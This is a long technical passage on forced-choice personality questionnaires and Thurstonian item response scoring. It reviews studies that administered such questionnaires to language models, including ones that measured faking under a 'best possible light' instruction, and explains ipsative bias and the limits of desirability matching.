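Reliability can also come from asking more questions. Schulte and colleagues' graded questionnaire reached reliabilities of .93 to .97, compared with .88 to .96 for the rating version, but it needed 119 answers instead of 42 because many statements appeared in several pairs. In Okada and colleagues' study, 60 statements produced 60 answers in the rating format but only 30 in the graded one, which they acknowledge may put the graded format at a disadvantage.

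Zhang and colleagues' participants found the forced-choice versions more mentally demanding than the rating scales. This conflicts with the claim in *Development of a Forced-Choice Personality Inventory via Thurstonian Item Response Theory (TIRT)* that comparing two statements takes less effort than rating each one. The participants' reports are better evidence, at least of how the task feels. Li and colleagues speculate that the extra work of comparing three statements might make language models answer more honestly, but they did not test this. The difficulty could just as well make the answers more random.

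### The middle option

A graded scale with an odd number of options has a middle option, which lets respondents say that both statements fit equally well. Without it, respondents who have no preference have to invent one. Schulte and colleagues leave open which design is better, but suspect that the middle option may especially attract people who are faking.

Zhang and colleagues' results favour keeping the middle option when the respondents are people. The four- and five-option versions were about equally reliable and drew similar reactions from participants. Participants using the four-option version had a moderate tendency to give extreme answers regardless of content, while those using the five-option version had only weak tendencies to choose the extremes or the middle. Zhang and colleagues recommend five options when extreme answering is a concern. In the University of Illinois's announcement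 of the study, Zhang argues that such habits can also distort comparisons between cultures, since respondents in Asian cultures are more likely than Western ones to avoid the ends of a rating scale.

Okada and colleagues did not compare their seven-point scale with one without a midpoint. The results for people may not carry over to language models, because a person who answers "about the same" to one pair usually has a preference about the next, while a model may not.

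### The prompts in the two studies

Okada and colleagues put the whole prompt in a single message. It began with the line "YOU ARE THE RESPONDENT", followed by five sentences describing an invented person's traits and an instruction to answer as that person would. It then gave either the honest instruction, to present yourself as you really are, or the fake-good instruction, to present yourself "in the best possible light", both taken from a 1997 study of people. It ended with a question about which of two statements, labelled LEFT and RIGHT, described the respondent more accurately and by how much, to be answered with a single whole number from 1 to 7.

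For each invented person, the researchers shuffled the pairs once and kept the same order under both the honest and fake-good instructions. The two prompts therefore differ only in the instruction, so any systematic difference between the answers should come from it.

Li and colleagues asked the model to rank three statements by "how similar they are to your nature as an AI". They showed one block at a time and repeated each block with its statements in all six possible orders. The prompt defined first place as closely resembling the model, second as fitting in part, and third as "not similar to me at all".

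These labels mix a ranking with a rating. A ranking only shows that one statement fits better than another, but "not similar to me at all" rates a single statement on its own. If three statements describe a model equally well, it still has to label one of them completely wrong, and if none of them is accurate, it has to label one very similar. A model that takes the labels literally may refuse or give two statements the same rank. Okada and colleagues' labels avoid this problem because each one describes a difference between the two statements.

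### Refusals and invalid answers

A language model can refuse a question, add commentary or answer in the wrong form. Forced choice makes this more likely in one respect, because matching puts unflattering statements together. Li and colleagues found that statements such as "insult people" can trigger a model's safety training. On a rating scale, the model can answer that such a statement is nothing like it, but in a block of three it has to rank every statement.

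When a model gave an invalid answer, such as ranking all three statements equally, Li and colleagues regenerated it until the ranking was valid. They acknowledge that this may affect the authenticity of the results. A tie may be the model's most accurate answer, and replacing it with an order makes the final data look as complete and decisive as those from a model with clear preferences.

This is harder to interpret in the main comparison, which Li and colleagues ran at temperature zero, where a repeated prompt should mostly get the same answer. A valid ranking on a repeat must have come from leftover randomness or a change in the request, and they don't say which.

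Okada and colleagues accepted an answer if it contained the expected number of whole numbers, all between 1 and 7. They resent failed requests with identical wording up to three more times, after which no failures remained. In the earlier stage, where models rated the desirability of the statements, they had planned to handle failures by adding a reminder that some statements might mention sensitive topics. Leaving the reminder out of the questionnaire was sensible, since it could change how a model describes a person.

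Their design probably also prevented many refusals, because the models described an invented person instead of themselves and could answer "About the same" where Li and colleagues would have rejected a tie. Neither study reports how many answers needed a second attempt or which blocks they came from. Those counts would show whether the models had trouble with particular statements and how much of the data came from answers given only after repeated requests.

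## How choices are turned into trait scores

The simplest way to score a forced-choice questionnaire is to count how often the respondent chose a statement for each trait, as Edwards did. The resulting scores are ipsative, so they can't show which of two respondents has more of a trait. The Thurstonian item response model estimates scores that can be compared between respondents, if they choose roughly as the model assumes.

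### Why counts add up to the same total

Suppose Ana and Ben answer a questionnaire of ten pairs of statements, comparing each of five traits once with every other trait. All the statements are positively keyed, and emotional stability replaces neuroticism, so a high score looks good on every trait. From each pair, Ana and Ben choose the statement they would rate higher on a 7-point scale.

| Trait | Ana's average rating | Ben's average rating | Ana's choices | Ben's choices |
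|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 6.8 | 3.0 | 4 | 4 |
| Conscientiousness | 6.5 | 2.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Extraversion | 6.2 | 2.4 | 2 | 2 |
| Openness | 5.9 | 2.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Emotional stability | 5.6 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 31.0 | 12.0 | 10 | 10 |

Ana would rate herself 3.8 points higher than Ben on every trait, yet their counts are identical because each choice records only which trait is higher. Each of them makes ten choices, so each total is ten. The counts can even rank people in the wrong order. Someone who rates themselves 2.0 on emotional stability and 1.5 on everything else would choose the stability statement all four times and score 4, while Ana, who rates herself 5.6 on stability, scores 0.

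Normative scores, such as the rating averages in the table, allow comparisons between people that ipsative scores don't. *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2012) cites an example from the 1970s of a group of scientists with a low average ipsative score for aesthetic interests. The average may be low only because their theoretical interests are so strong, so it doesn't show that scientists care less about beauty than other people do.

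The constant total also distorts the correlations between traits. If the scores $X_1, \dots, X_k$ on $k$ traits always add up to the same number, their sum has no variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_{i} X_i\Big) = \sum_i \operatorname{Var}(X_i) + \sum_{i \ne j} \operatorname{Cov}(X_i, X_j) = 0.$$

The variances are positive, so the covariances must add up to a negative number. When every trait has the same variance $\sigma^2$, the equation becomes $k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\bar r\sigma^2 = 0$, where $\bar r$ is the average correlation between two different traits, and so

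$$\bar r = -\frac{1}{k-1}.$$

With counting, the average correlation between traits is −0.5 for three traits and −0.25 for five, whatever the respondents are like. Okada and colleagues took the trait correlations for their personas from a meta-analysis of human data. With neuroticism reversed into emotional stability, all ten correlations between the Big Five are positive, and they average 0.31. Counting would change that average to −0.25 because of how the scores are calculated.

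The covariances between ipsative scores and any external measure, such as sales figures, must also add up to zero. If conscientiousness scores correlate positively with sales, at least one other trait's scores must correlate negatively, even if that trait does not reduce sales.

Counting also makes it hard to tell how reliable the scores are. The usual reliability statistics measure how similarly a respondent answers statements about the same trait. In a forced choice, a conscientious person may rank one conscientiousness statement first and another last because the second was grouped with statements that fit even better. This counts as inconsistency, although the person answered accurately both times.

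Adding traits weakens these effects. With thirty traits, counting forces an average correlation of only −0.03 between trait scores, and few people are high or low on nearly all of the traits, so counting badly distorts few profiles. Several studies of well-designed questionnaires with thirty or more traits found that counts ranked people in much the same order as ratings did. A Big Five questionnaire has too few traits to benefit.

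### Points for ranks in Li and colleagues' questionnaire

Li and colleagues scored their blocks of three with a version of counting. The language model ranks the statements, and each rank earns points for the trait that the statement measures:

| Rank | Positively keyed statement | Negatively keyed statement |
|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | −1 |
| Second | 0 | 0 |
| Third | −1 | +1 |

Because of the reversed points for negatively keyed statements, the five scores no longer have to add up to a constant. But desirability matching brings a similar constraint back. An invented block shows why, using three statements that Okada and colleagues' raters all scored at 9.00:

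- Complete tasks successfully (positively keyed for conscientiousness).
- Respect others (positively keyed for agreeableness).
- Remain calm under pressure (negatively keyed for neuroticism).

A model that ranks them in this order gains a point for conscientiousness, none for agreeableness and one for neuroticism. It gets the neuroticism point for ranking calmness third, even if it considers itself extremely calm. Subtracting neuroticism from the sum of the other traits gives $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$, and every other ranking of this block also gives zero. So does every ranking of a block of unflattering statements, such as "Get back at others", "Shirk my duties" and "Get stressed out easily".

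So if every block is either all flattering or all unflattering, then

$$A + C + E + O - N = 0$$

for every respondent, where the letters stand for the scores on the Big Five. A model can't look good on all five traits at once, and it can't look bad on all five either. Averaging over the six statement orders and the five versions of the questionnaire doesn't change this, because an average of zeros is zero. Li and colleagues' limit of two points does allow some blocks that break the pattern. "Don't talk a lot" (4.98) could share a block with "Enjoy wild flights of fantasy" (6.45), and the first is negatively keyed while the second is positively keyed. Blocks like this are only possible near the middle of the desirability scale, apart from a few statements whose keying doesn't match how they sound.

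Li and colleagues found that the language models' extraversion was low to moderate on the rating scale and much lower in the forced-choice version. They suggest that social patterns in the training text had inflated the ratings. But the scoring alone could have produced much of the drop, because the models also rated themselves high on conscientiousness and agreeableness, and a trait that loses most of its comparisons with stronger traits gets a very low count even when its true level is moderate.

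### From choices to latent utilities

In 1927, the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that when a person compares two things, each has some psychological value for them at that moment, and they pick the one with the larger value. *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2011) applied this idea to questionnaires that measure several traits. The resulting model is called the Thurstonian item response model.

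They start with the latent utility of a statement, which for a personality item is roughly how well the respondent thinks it describes them. For statement $i$, which measures trait $a$, the utility is

$$t_i = \mu_i + \lambda_i\theta_a + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the statement's average appeal across all respondents, and $\theta_a$ is the respondent's level on the trait, with 0 as the average and 1 as one standard deviation above it. The loading $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the statement's appeal depends on the trait, and is negative for a negatively keyed statement. The random part $\varepsilon_i$ is normally distributed and covers everything else that affects the statement's appeal to the respondent.

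The respondent prefers statement $i$ to statement $k$, which measures trait $b$, if $t_i - t_k$ is positive. Subtracting one utility from the other gives

$$t_i - t_k = (\mu_i - \mu_k) + \lambda_i\theta_a - \lambda_k\theta_b + (\varepsilon_i - \varepsilon_k).$$

The difference of the two random parts is also normal, with a variance equal to the sum of their variances, $\psi_i^2 + \psi_k^2$. The probability of choosing statement $i$ is therefore

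$$P(i \text{ over } k) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(\mu_i - \mu_k) + \lambda_i\theta_a - \lambda_k\theta_b}{\sqrt{\psi_i^2 + \psi_k^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ converts a number into the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below it. With two positively keyed statements, the probability rises with the trait behind the first and falls with the trait behind the second. If the respondent is average on both traits, only the difference in average appeal matters.

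The formula can distinguish Ana from Ben, which counting can't do. Suppose Ana is at +2 on every trait and Ben is at −2. If two positively keyed statements have the same loading, the trait terms cancel for both people and they answer alike. If the loadings are 1.2 and 0.6, the trait terms add up to $1.2 \times 2 - 0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ for Ana and −1.2 for Ben, so Ana leans towards the first statement and Ben towards the second. Pairs with opposite keys separate them much more clearly, but matching makes such pairs scarce. The next section covers which trait shifts go unnoticed as a result.

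The same framework handles rankings by treating each one as a set of pairwise comparisons. Comparisons that share a statement also share its random part, so they aren't fully independent. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares allow for this when they estimate the loadings but ignore it when they score individual respondents. They report that ignoring it overstates reliability only slightly.

In a questionnaire made of pairs, each statement appears in only one comparison, so we can't estimate from the data how much of the randomness in a choice comes from each statement. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares set the variance of each statement's random part to 0.5, which makes the denominator equal to 1.

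### The graded version

Okada and colleagues needed a model for answers from 1 to 7 instead of a simple choice. They take the difference between the trait-driven parts of the two utilities, right minus left, and divide it by $\sqrt 2$:

$$\eta_p = \frac{\lambda_R\theta_R - \lambda_L\theta_L}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The subscripts $L$ and $R$ stand for the left and right statements of pair $p$ and for the traits they measure. The difference between two independent quantities with equal standard deviations has a standard deviation $\sqrt 2$ times as large, so dividing by $\sqrt 2$ keeps $\eta_p$ on about the same scale as the corresponding quantity in the model fitted to the rating answers.

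Every pair also has six thresholds, $\kappa_{p1} < \kappa_{p2} < \dots < \kappa_{p6}$, which mark the boundaries between the seven answers. The probability that the answer $Y_p$ is $k$ or higher is

$$P(Y_p \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\eta_p - \kappa_{p,k-1})}}, \qquad k = 2, \dots, 7.$$

This is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 much as $\Phi$ does but less steeply.

One of the questionnaire's pairs has "Am concerned about others" (agreeableness) and "Carry out my plans" (conscientiousness), both scored at 8.87 for desirability. Suppose that the first appears on the left with a loading of 1.0 and the second on the right with a loading of 1.2, and that the respondent has an agreeableness of 1.5 and a conscientiousness of 0.5. (The loadings and trait levels are invented.) Then

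$$\eta = \frac{1.2 \times 0.5 - 1.0 \times 1.5}{\sqrt 2} = \frac{-0.9}{1.414} \approx -0.64.$$

A single threshold at 0 distinguishes only between preferring the left statement and preferring the right one. The chance of preferring the right statement is then $1/(1 + e^{0.64}) \approx 0.35$. The respondent is one standard deviation more agreeable than conscientious but would still choose the conscientiousness statement about one time in three. A single answer gives little information about the respondent's traits, so the questionnaire needs many pairs.

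Six thresholds spread the same tendency over the whole scale. If they lie at −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the respondent's answers have these probabilities:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 13% | 16% | 24% | 22% | 14% | 6% | 4% |

A slight preference for the left statement is the most likely answer, with "about the same" close behind.

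Each pair has its own thresholds, so the thresholds also absorb any preference that all respondents share. If nearly everyone finds the right statement more flattering, answers cluster at 6 and 7, the estimated thresholds move down, and a 6 has little effect on a respondent's trait scores. Schulte and colleagues suggest that their item response model had already discounted the badly matched pairs, and it would have done so in this way.

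But the thresholds only absorb what is common to everyone in the data, so the scores depend on the choice of data. Okada and colleagues fitted one statistical model to the forced-choice answers of all nine language models under both honest and fake-good instructions, up to 900 completed questionnaires (nine models, 50 personas, two instructions). Because the thresholds and loadings are the same for both instructions, when a fake-good instruction changes the answers, the change has to appear in the trait scores, which is what the researchers wanted to measure.

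### Estimating traits from many differences

To score a respondent, the model looks for the trait levels that best explain all the answers together. The six-answer example below uses the pair above, again with one threshold at 0, and supposes that the questionnaire contains six pairs with these same loadings. The respondent prefers the agreeableness statement in four and the conscientiousness statement in two. Two candidate profiles are:

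| | Agreeableness 1.5, conscientiousness 0.5 | Agreeableness 0.5, conscientiousness 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the agreeableness statement | 65% | 29% |
| Chance of choosing the conscientiousness statement | 35% | 71% |
| Chance of these six answers | $0.65^4 \times 0.35^2 \approx 0.022$ | $0.29^4 \times 0.71^2 \approx 0.003$ |

The answers are about six and a half times as probable under the first profile as under the second, which is evidence that the respondent is more agreeable than conscientious.

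The model also takes into account how common each profile is before any answers come in. Okada and colleagues assume a standard normal prior for every trait, meaning that most respondents are near 0 and few are beyond 2 in either direction. The two profiles in the table are equally far from the average, so they are equally common under the prior. A respondent who is average on both traits is about three and a half times as common as the first profile. For that respondent each choice is a coin toss, so the six answers have a probability of $0.5^6 \approx 0.016$, slightly lower than the 0.022 for the first profile. Taking both the prior and the answers into account, the average profile is about 2.5 times as probable as the first. With 24 pairs and the same two-to-one split of answers, the first profile would be slightly more probable.

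Scores based on few comparisons therefore stay close to 0, whatever the respondent is like. This affects everyone with equally informative answers in the same way, so it shrinks the differences between respondents more than it changes their order. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares found this shrinkage in simulated questionnaires with 12 comparisons per trait. Okada and colleagues' questionnaire also has 12 per trait, but its graded answers carry more information than plain choices.

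The prior also sets the scale of the scores, so a conscientiousness of 1.0 is about one standard deviation above the average of the questionnaires in the analysis. In Okada and colleagues' study, language models playing invented people filled out all of these questionnaires, half of them under an instruction to look good. The scores are normative in that they can be used to compare respondents in the study, but they don't place a model within the human population.

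Okada and colleagues treat the five traits as independent in the prior, although they drew their personas from a distribution in which some traits correlate (agreeableness and conscientiousness, for example, at 0.43). The estimates can still correlate if the answers support it, but the scores on other traits don't improve the estimate of a weakly measured one. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares estimate the correlations between traits and include them in the prior, which they say makes the scores more precise.

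### Counts and model-based scores from the same answers

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares tested the difference in their 2012 article on the Customer Contact Styles Questionnaire, a commercial test for sales and customer service jobs. It measures 16 traits with 128 positively keyed statements in 32 blocks of four. Respondents rate each statement in a block on a 5-point scale, then pick the one most like them and the one least like them. The researchers could therefore score both the ratings and the choices of the same 610 people, who were either job applicants or volunteers seeking feedback.

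| | Ratings, summed | Choices, counted | Choices, Thurstonian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over a person's 16 standardized scores, lowest to highest person | −1.56 to 1.44 | −0.13 to 0.12 | −1.22 to 1.03 |
| Average correlation between traits | 0.22 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| Median reliability | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

Counting choices removed almost all differences in people's overall trait level, and the Thurstonian model restored most of them. One person's ratings were below average on most traits. Counting put most of that person's scores above average to offset a few very low ones, but the model-based scores stayed close to the ratings. The average correlation between the counted traits was −0.07, which matches the value of $-1/(k-1)$ for $k = 16$ traits.

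The Thurstonian model also gave more sensible results on job performance. In a separate group of 219 call centre staff, the researchers compared trait scores with each person's annual bonus. With scores based on counts, flexibility and persuasiveness correlated negatively with the bonus, at −0.21 and −0.14. With the Thurstonian model, all five significant correlations were positive, and they involved traits one would expect to matter in a technical call centre, such as attention to detail.

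Thurstonian scoring improved whole profiles but ranked people on individual traits only slightly better than counts did, as one would expect with as many as 16 traits. The median correlation between counts and summed ratings was 0.68, and the median correlation between Thurstonian scores and ratings scored with an item response model was 0.70. The comparison slightly favors the choices, since respondents rated the same statements just before choosing between them and may have tried to be consistent.

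Brown and Maydeu-Olivares conclude that there is no reason to keep ipsative scoring. Their conclusion holds for questionnaires with hundreds of respondents, but estimating a loading for every statement requires many respondents with different trait levels. Li and colleagues tested six language models with 120 statements. Repeating the questionnaire doesn't add this variation, because each model's traits stay the same. Okada and colleagues obtained different trait levels by having each model play 50 different people.

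In their 2011 article, Brown and Maydeu-Olivares used a simulation to show how well the model can do when its assumptions are true. They generated answers from 1,000 respondents and measured recovery, the correlation between the estimated scores and the true ones. The simulated questionnaire had 60 statements in 30 pairs, with 12 statements for each of five traits, the same layout that Okada and colleagues later used.

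| Block format | All statements positively keyed | Positive and negative statements combined |
|---|---|---|
| 30 pairs | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 20 blocks of three | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 15 blocks of four | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Grouping the same 60 statements into larger blocks produces more comparisons and improves recovery, but most of the gain comes from the keying. The simulated respondents gave ungraded choices and rankings. They also followed the Thurstonian model exactly, so the figures are close to the best that real respondents could achieve with these formats.

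### What the model assumes

The scoring formulas work only if a respondent's choices depend on how well the statements fit. They have no term for picking the left statement out of habit or answering "about the same" to avoid a decision. If a language model does either, the formulas treat that behaviour as evidence about traits or as noise.

Each statement must also depend on a single trait, and its appeal must rise or fall steadily with that trait. "I keep my paperwork in order" meets this requirement, since more conscientious people find it more accurate. "My attention to detail is about average" doesn't, because it fits people in the middle best and becomes less accurate toward either extreme. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares say that existing personality questionnaires mostly use statements of the first kind. Okada and colleagues' statements also look like this, although some may depend on more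 than the trait they are meant to measure, such as the openness statement about tax money for artists.

The hardest assumption to justify is invariance, which means that a statement has the same measurement properties wherever it appears. "Respect others" should have the same loading on a rating scale, in a pair with "Remain calm under pressure", and in a pair with any other statement. Designers need invariance to estimate the properties of a pool of statements once and then combine the statements freely into new questionnaires.

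Fu, Kyllonen and Tan (2024), in *From Likert to Forced Choice*, tested it on an assessment of interpersonal and intrapersonal skills. They gave people two rating versions and five forced-choice versions made of pairs, with many statements in common. Three of the forced-choice versions paired each statement with one it had already appeared with in a block of three, and the other two paired it with a new one. They estimated the statements' properties in each version and compared them.

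The statements' properties changed between the rating scale and the pairs, and they changed again when statements were paired with new partners. They generally stayed the same when a pair was made by dropping one statement from a block of three. So how people read a statement seems to depend on which statements appear with it. Fu and colleagues found hints about the causes of these effects but nothing definitive. One possibility is that a vague statement takes on a more specific meaning beside a specific one. "Worry about things" may suggest anxiety next to "Seldom get mad" but thoughtfulness next to "Have difficulty understanding abstract ideas".

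The finding matters little for Okada and colleagues' scores, because they estimated the loadings for ratings and forced choices separately and each statement has only one partner throughout the questionnaire. It would matter if someone swapped a few pairs for better-matched ones and kept the old loadings. It would matter still more if someone used loadings estimated from people's ratings to score a language model's choices, which assumes the loadings are the same across formats and kinds of respondent. Li and colleagues gave statements new partners in their five versions but gave a first place the same number of points in every block, so their averages hide any effect of context instead of correcting for it.

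### Ideal points and neural networks

Stephen Stark, Oleksandr Chernyshenko and Fritz Drasgow published a different model for pairs in 2005. According to Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, it treats a choice as two separate judgments, in which the respondent accepts one statement and rejects the other. If $p_i$ is the probability of accepting statement $i$ on its own and $p_k$ that of accepting statement $k$, the probability of choosing $i$ is

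$$P(i \text{ over } k) = \frac{p_i(1-p_k)}{p_i(1-p_k) + (1-p_i)p_k}.$$

The denominator covers only the two outcomes in which one statement is accepted and the other rejected, since accepting or rejecting both doesn't settle the choice. Someone who would accept the first statement with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.6 chooses the first with probability $0.32/(0.32 + 0.12) \approx 0.73$.

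In this model, Stark and his colleagues describe $p_i$ with a bell-shaped curve over the trait. The curve peaks at the statement's ideal point, which is the trait level the statement describes most accurately, and falls off on both sides. A designer can therefore include statements that best fit people in the middle, such as "My attention to detail is about average", which the Thurstonian model can't use.

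With ordinary statements, the two approaches are nearly the same. If $p_i$ and $p_k$ follow the logistic function, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $(1-p_i)(1-p_k)$ shows that the odds of choosing $i$ equal the odds of accepting $i$ divided by the odds of accepting $k$. The logarithm of the odds of choosing $i$ is then a difference between two quantities that each depend on one trait, as in the graded Thurstonian model. The larger practical difference is that Stark and his colleagues treated the properties of the statements as known, usually from an earlier study in which people rated the statements one at a time. Fu and colleagues' results make that step doubtful.

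Recent work replaces these formulas with neural networks. In *A Forced-Choice Neural Cognitive Diagnostic Model of Personality Testing*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that the older models are slow to estimate and assume simple linear relationships. Their network learns numbers for each respondent's level on each trait, the difficulty of each statement, and how sharply each statement separates respondents. It subtracts the difficulty from the trait level, multiplies the result by the statement's sharpness, and passes it through two more layers to produce a score for the statement. Training adjusts all the numbers so that statements the respondent ranked higher get higher scores.

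The weights in the last two layers can't be negative, so a higher trait level never lowers the score of a statement about that trait. This means the learned numbers can be read as trait levels. The constraint doesn't suit negatively keyed statements, and in one dataset, a Big Five questionnaire with 372 respondents, the researchers treated positive and negative statements as measuring separate traits. The network then estimates ten traits instead of five, and nothing in it links agreement with "Shirk my duties" to low conscientiousness.

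The researchers report accurate results on that dataset, on a company's business personality test with 1,433 respondents, and on simulated data. But they train the network to predict how respondents rank statements, and predicting the rankings well doesn't guarantee that trait scores are comparable between people. Ana and Ben rank every pair in their questionnaire the same way, so a network trained only on those choices would have no basis for giving them different scores. Speed is also a weaker argument for the network than it sounds, because Brown and Maydeu-Olivares report that their estimation method is fast, although in 2012 they couldn't compute standard errors or measures of fit for questionnaires with more than about 100 statements.

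## Why matched blocks barely register a shift on every trait at once

If a respondent becomes more agreeable, conscientious, extraverted and open, and less neurotic, all by the same amount, every score on a rating scale moves, but the answers to a desirability-matched questionnaire hardly change. Each matched choice depends on the difference in appeal between two statements, and the change makes both more appealing. Pretending to have changed in this way produces the same answers. So when scores from matched pairs barely move under a fake-good instruction, the respondent may have answered honestly or may have shifted on every trait at once.

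### The same shift in two kinds of pair

The earlier scoring example had "Am concerned about others" on the left, with a loading of 1.0, and "Carry out my plans" on the right, with a loading of 1.2. The respondent's agreeableness was 1.5 and their conscientiousness 0.5. Now raise both traits by 1, and compare what happens if the statement on the right is the negatively keyed "Shirk my duties", with a loading of −1.2. (The loadings are invented, as before.)

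| | "Carry out my plans" on the right | "Shirk my duties" on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled difference before the rise | −0.636 | −1.485 |
| Scaled difference after the rise | −0.495 | −3.041 |
| Change | 0.14 | −1.56 |
| Chance of preferring the right statement | 35% to 38% | 18% to 5% |
| Average answer on the 7-point scale | 3.4 to 3.6 | 2.7 to 1.7 |

The rise is equally large in both columns, but it moves the scaled difference eleven times as far when the statements point in opposite directions. In general, if both traits rise by $\delta$, the scaled difference changes by

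$$\frac{\delta(\lambda_R - \lambda_L)}{\sqrt 2}.$$

When every trait shifts by the same amount, the change in preference between two positively keyed statements depends only on the difference between their loadings, and it is zero if the loadings are equal. If one statement is negatively keyed, the sizes of the two loadings add instead. Two negatively keyed statements behave like two positively keyed ones, because a rise in every trait makes both less appealing. Negatively keyed statements therefore help detect the shift only when they are paired with positively keyed ones.

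### The keying of the published pairs

The 12 mixed-key pairs in Okada and colleagues' questionnaire give little protection against this problem, because they are exactly the 12 pairs that contain a neuroticism statement, and low neuroticism looks good. "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure" have opposite keys only because the first counts toward agreeableness and the second counts against neuroticism. A respondent who becomes both more considerate and calmer finds both statements more accurate.

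If we reverse neuroticism into emotional stability, the two statements in each of the 30 pairs are keyed in the same direction, positively in 16 pairs and negatively in 14. Okada and colleagues don't mention this, but it can be inferred from their published list of pairs.

Answers to the 12 pairs change a lot when, for example, agreeableness and neuroticism rise together. Hardly any answers change when agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion and openness all rise and neuroticism falls, which is the profile of a respondent trying to look good.

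Tight matching made this outcome almost unavoidable. Among the 60 selected statements, every one that describes the desirable end of a trait scores at least 6.45 for desirability, and every one that describes an undesirable end scores at most 4.98. A pair with one statement of each kind would have a gap of at least 1.47 points, eight times the largest gap in the questionnaire. The optimisation program could keep the gaps small by satisfying the keying rule through neuroticism.

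### How far the scores would move

The loadings within a pair are rarely identical, so a uniform shift has some effect on the answers. But the prior keeps scores near the average when the answers contain little information, which reduces how much of the shift appears in the scores.

A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. If every desirable trait rises by the same amount, the share of the rise that reaches the scores is approximately

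$$\frac{J}{J + 5}, \qquad J = 0.32 \sum_{p=1}^{30} \frac{(\lambda_R - \lambda_L)^2}{2}.$$

$J$ measures how much information the 30 answers give about the common level of the traits. The factor 0.32 is the information in one 7-point answer with the thresholds from the earlier example (−2.5 to 2.5). The 5 is the weight of the prior, one unit for each of five independent traits. Statements that describe the undesirable end of a trait get a negative loading.

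| Loadings in the 30 pairs | Share of a uniform rise that reaches the scores |
|---|---|
| 1.0 with 1.2 in every pair | 4% |
| Spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 and paired at random | 14% |
| 0.5 with 1.5 in every pair | 49% |
| 1.0 with 1.2, but 12 pairs combine a desirable with an undesirable end | 65% |

The prior causes only part of the problem. Without it, the estimate of the common level in the first row would have a standard error of about 2.3 standard deviations, which is too large for the estimate to be useful. The prior pulls this poorly measured level toward the average. If the prior included the correlations between traits found in people, the share in the first row would rise from 4% to about 8%.

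Okada and colleagues measure faking by dividing the average change in a trait score between the honest and fake-good conditions by the standard deviation of that change across the 50 personas. They classify effect sizes up to 0.2 as practically negligible. Under the assumptions of the first row, a true rise of one standard deviation on all five traits would produce an effect size of about 1.5 on the rating scale and 0.07 in the matched pairs. So the design and the prior could in principle account for nearly all of the difference between a large effect in ratings and a small one in matched pairs.

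There are three reasons not to take the 0.07 too literally. The calculation assumes that answers are as random as the scoring model implies. A language model that answers more consistently would have a smaller spread of changes and so a larger effect. The real loadings could also differ more within pairs than the assumed 1.0 and 1.2. Finally, a uniform shift is the extreme case. If a model told to impress raised its conscientiousness much more than its openness, the matched pairs would register the difference, so a small measured effect is good evidence against uneven faking.

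### Good recovery without the overall level

Okada and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They note that a format could appear to reduce faking just by pushing every score towards the average, and they rule this out by showing that the scores recover the personas' known traits. That check can detect a questionnaire that produces no usable scores, but it is much less likely to detect one that measures everything except the overall level.

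Because the personas have the trait correlations of real people, about 45% of the variance in their profiles comes from overall level, which is how high a persona is on all the desirable traits together. A questionnaire that measured the differences between a persona's traits perfectly, and did not measure its overall level at all, would still produce trait scores that correlate with the true ones at $\sqrt{1 - 0.45} \approx 0.74$. Okada and colleagues count any correlation of 0.70 or more as strong.

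Bürkner, Schulte and Holling (2019), in *On the Statistical and Practical Limitations of Thurstonian IRT Models*, studied the problem by simulation. They argue that a designer can't match the statements in a block on desirability and also mix their keys, because respondents will easily spot the negatively keyed statement as the worse one. They therefore asked how well the Thurstonian model does with same-key blocks alone. They simulated 2,000 respondents ranking blocks of three statements, under 180 combinations of the number of traits, the number of blocks, the loadings and the correlations between traits. The table shows recovery for five traits with high loadings. (The paper gives reliabilities, which are the squares of these correlations.)

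| Blocks per trait | True correlation between traits | Same-key blocks | Mixed-key blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 27 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 27 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

The rows with correlations of 0.3 are closest to a matched Big Five questionnaire, because the human correlations average 0.31 once neuroticism is reversed. Bürkner and colleagues also used correlations from a real Big Five test, and same-key blocks did better there, with a recovery of 0.88 for nine blocks per trait. But neuroticism was not reversed in that condition, so same-key blocks put statements about being anxious beside statements about being diligent, which desirability matching would not allow.

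In the same-key conditions, high scores also came out too low and low scores too high, more so than with mixed keys. With three unrelated traits and 27 blocks per trait, the estimated correlations between traits were −0.26, −0.47 and −0.48 instead of 0. Simple counting would force an average of −0.5, so the model brought back much of the ipsative scoring it was meant to remove. Mixed-key blocks gave correlations between −0.05 and 0.01.

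Measuring many more traits helped in the simulations. With 30 traits, recovery from same-key blocks reached 0.95 when the correlations between traits came from a commercial personality test, where some are negative, but only 0.84 when all the traits correlated at 0.3. Bürkner and colleagues consider the second case unrealistic and suggest that tests of about 30 traits may be usable. Schulte et al. (2020), however, found that Thurstonian scores from same-key statements remain partly ipsative even with 30 traits, and they warn that this makes the scores' correlations with outside measures hard to interpret. A Big Five questionnaire measures only five traits, so it can't use this remedy.

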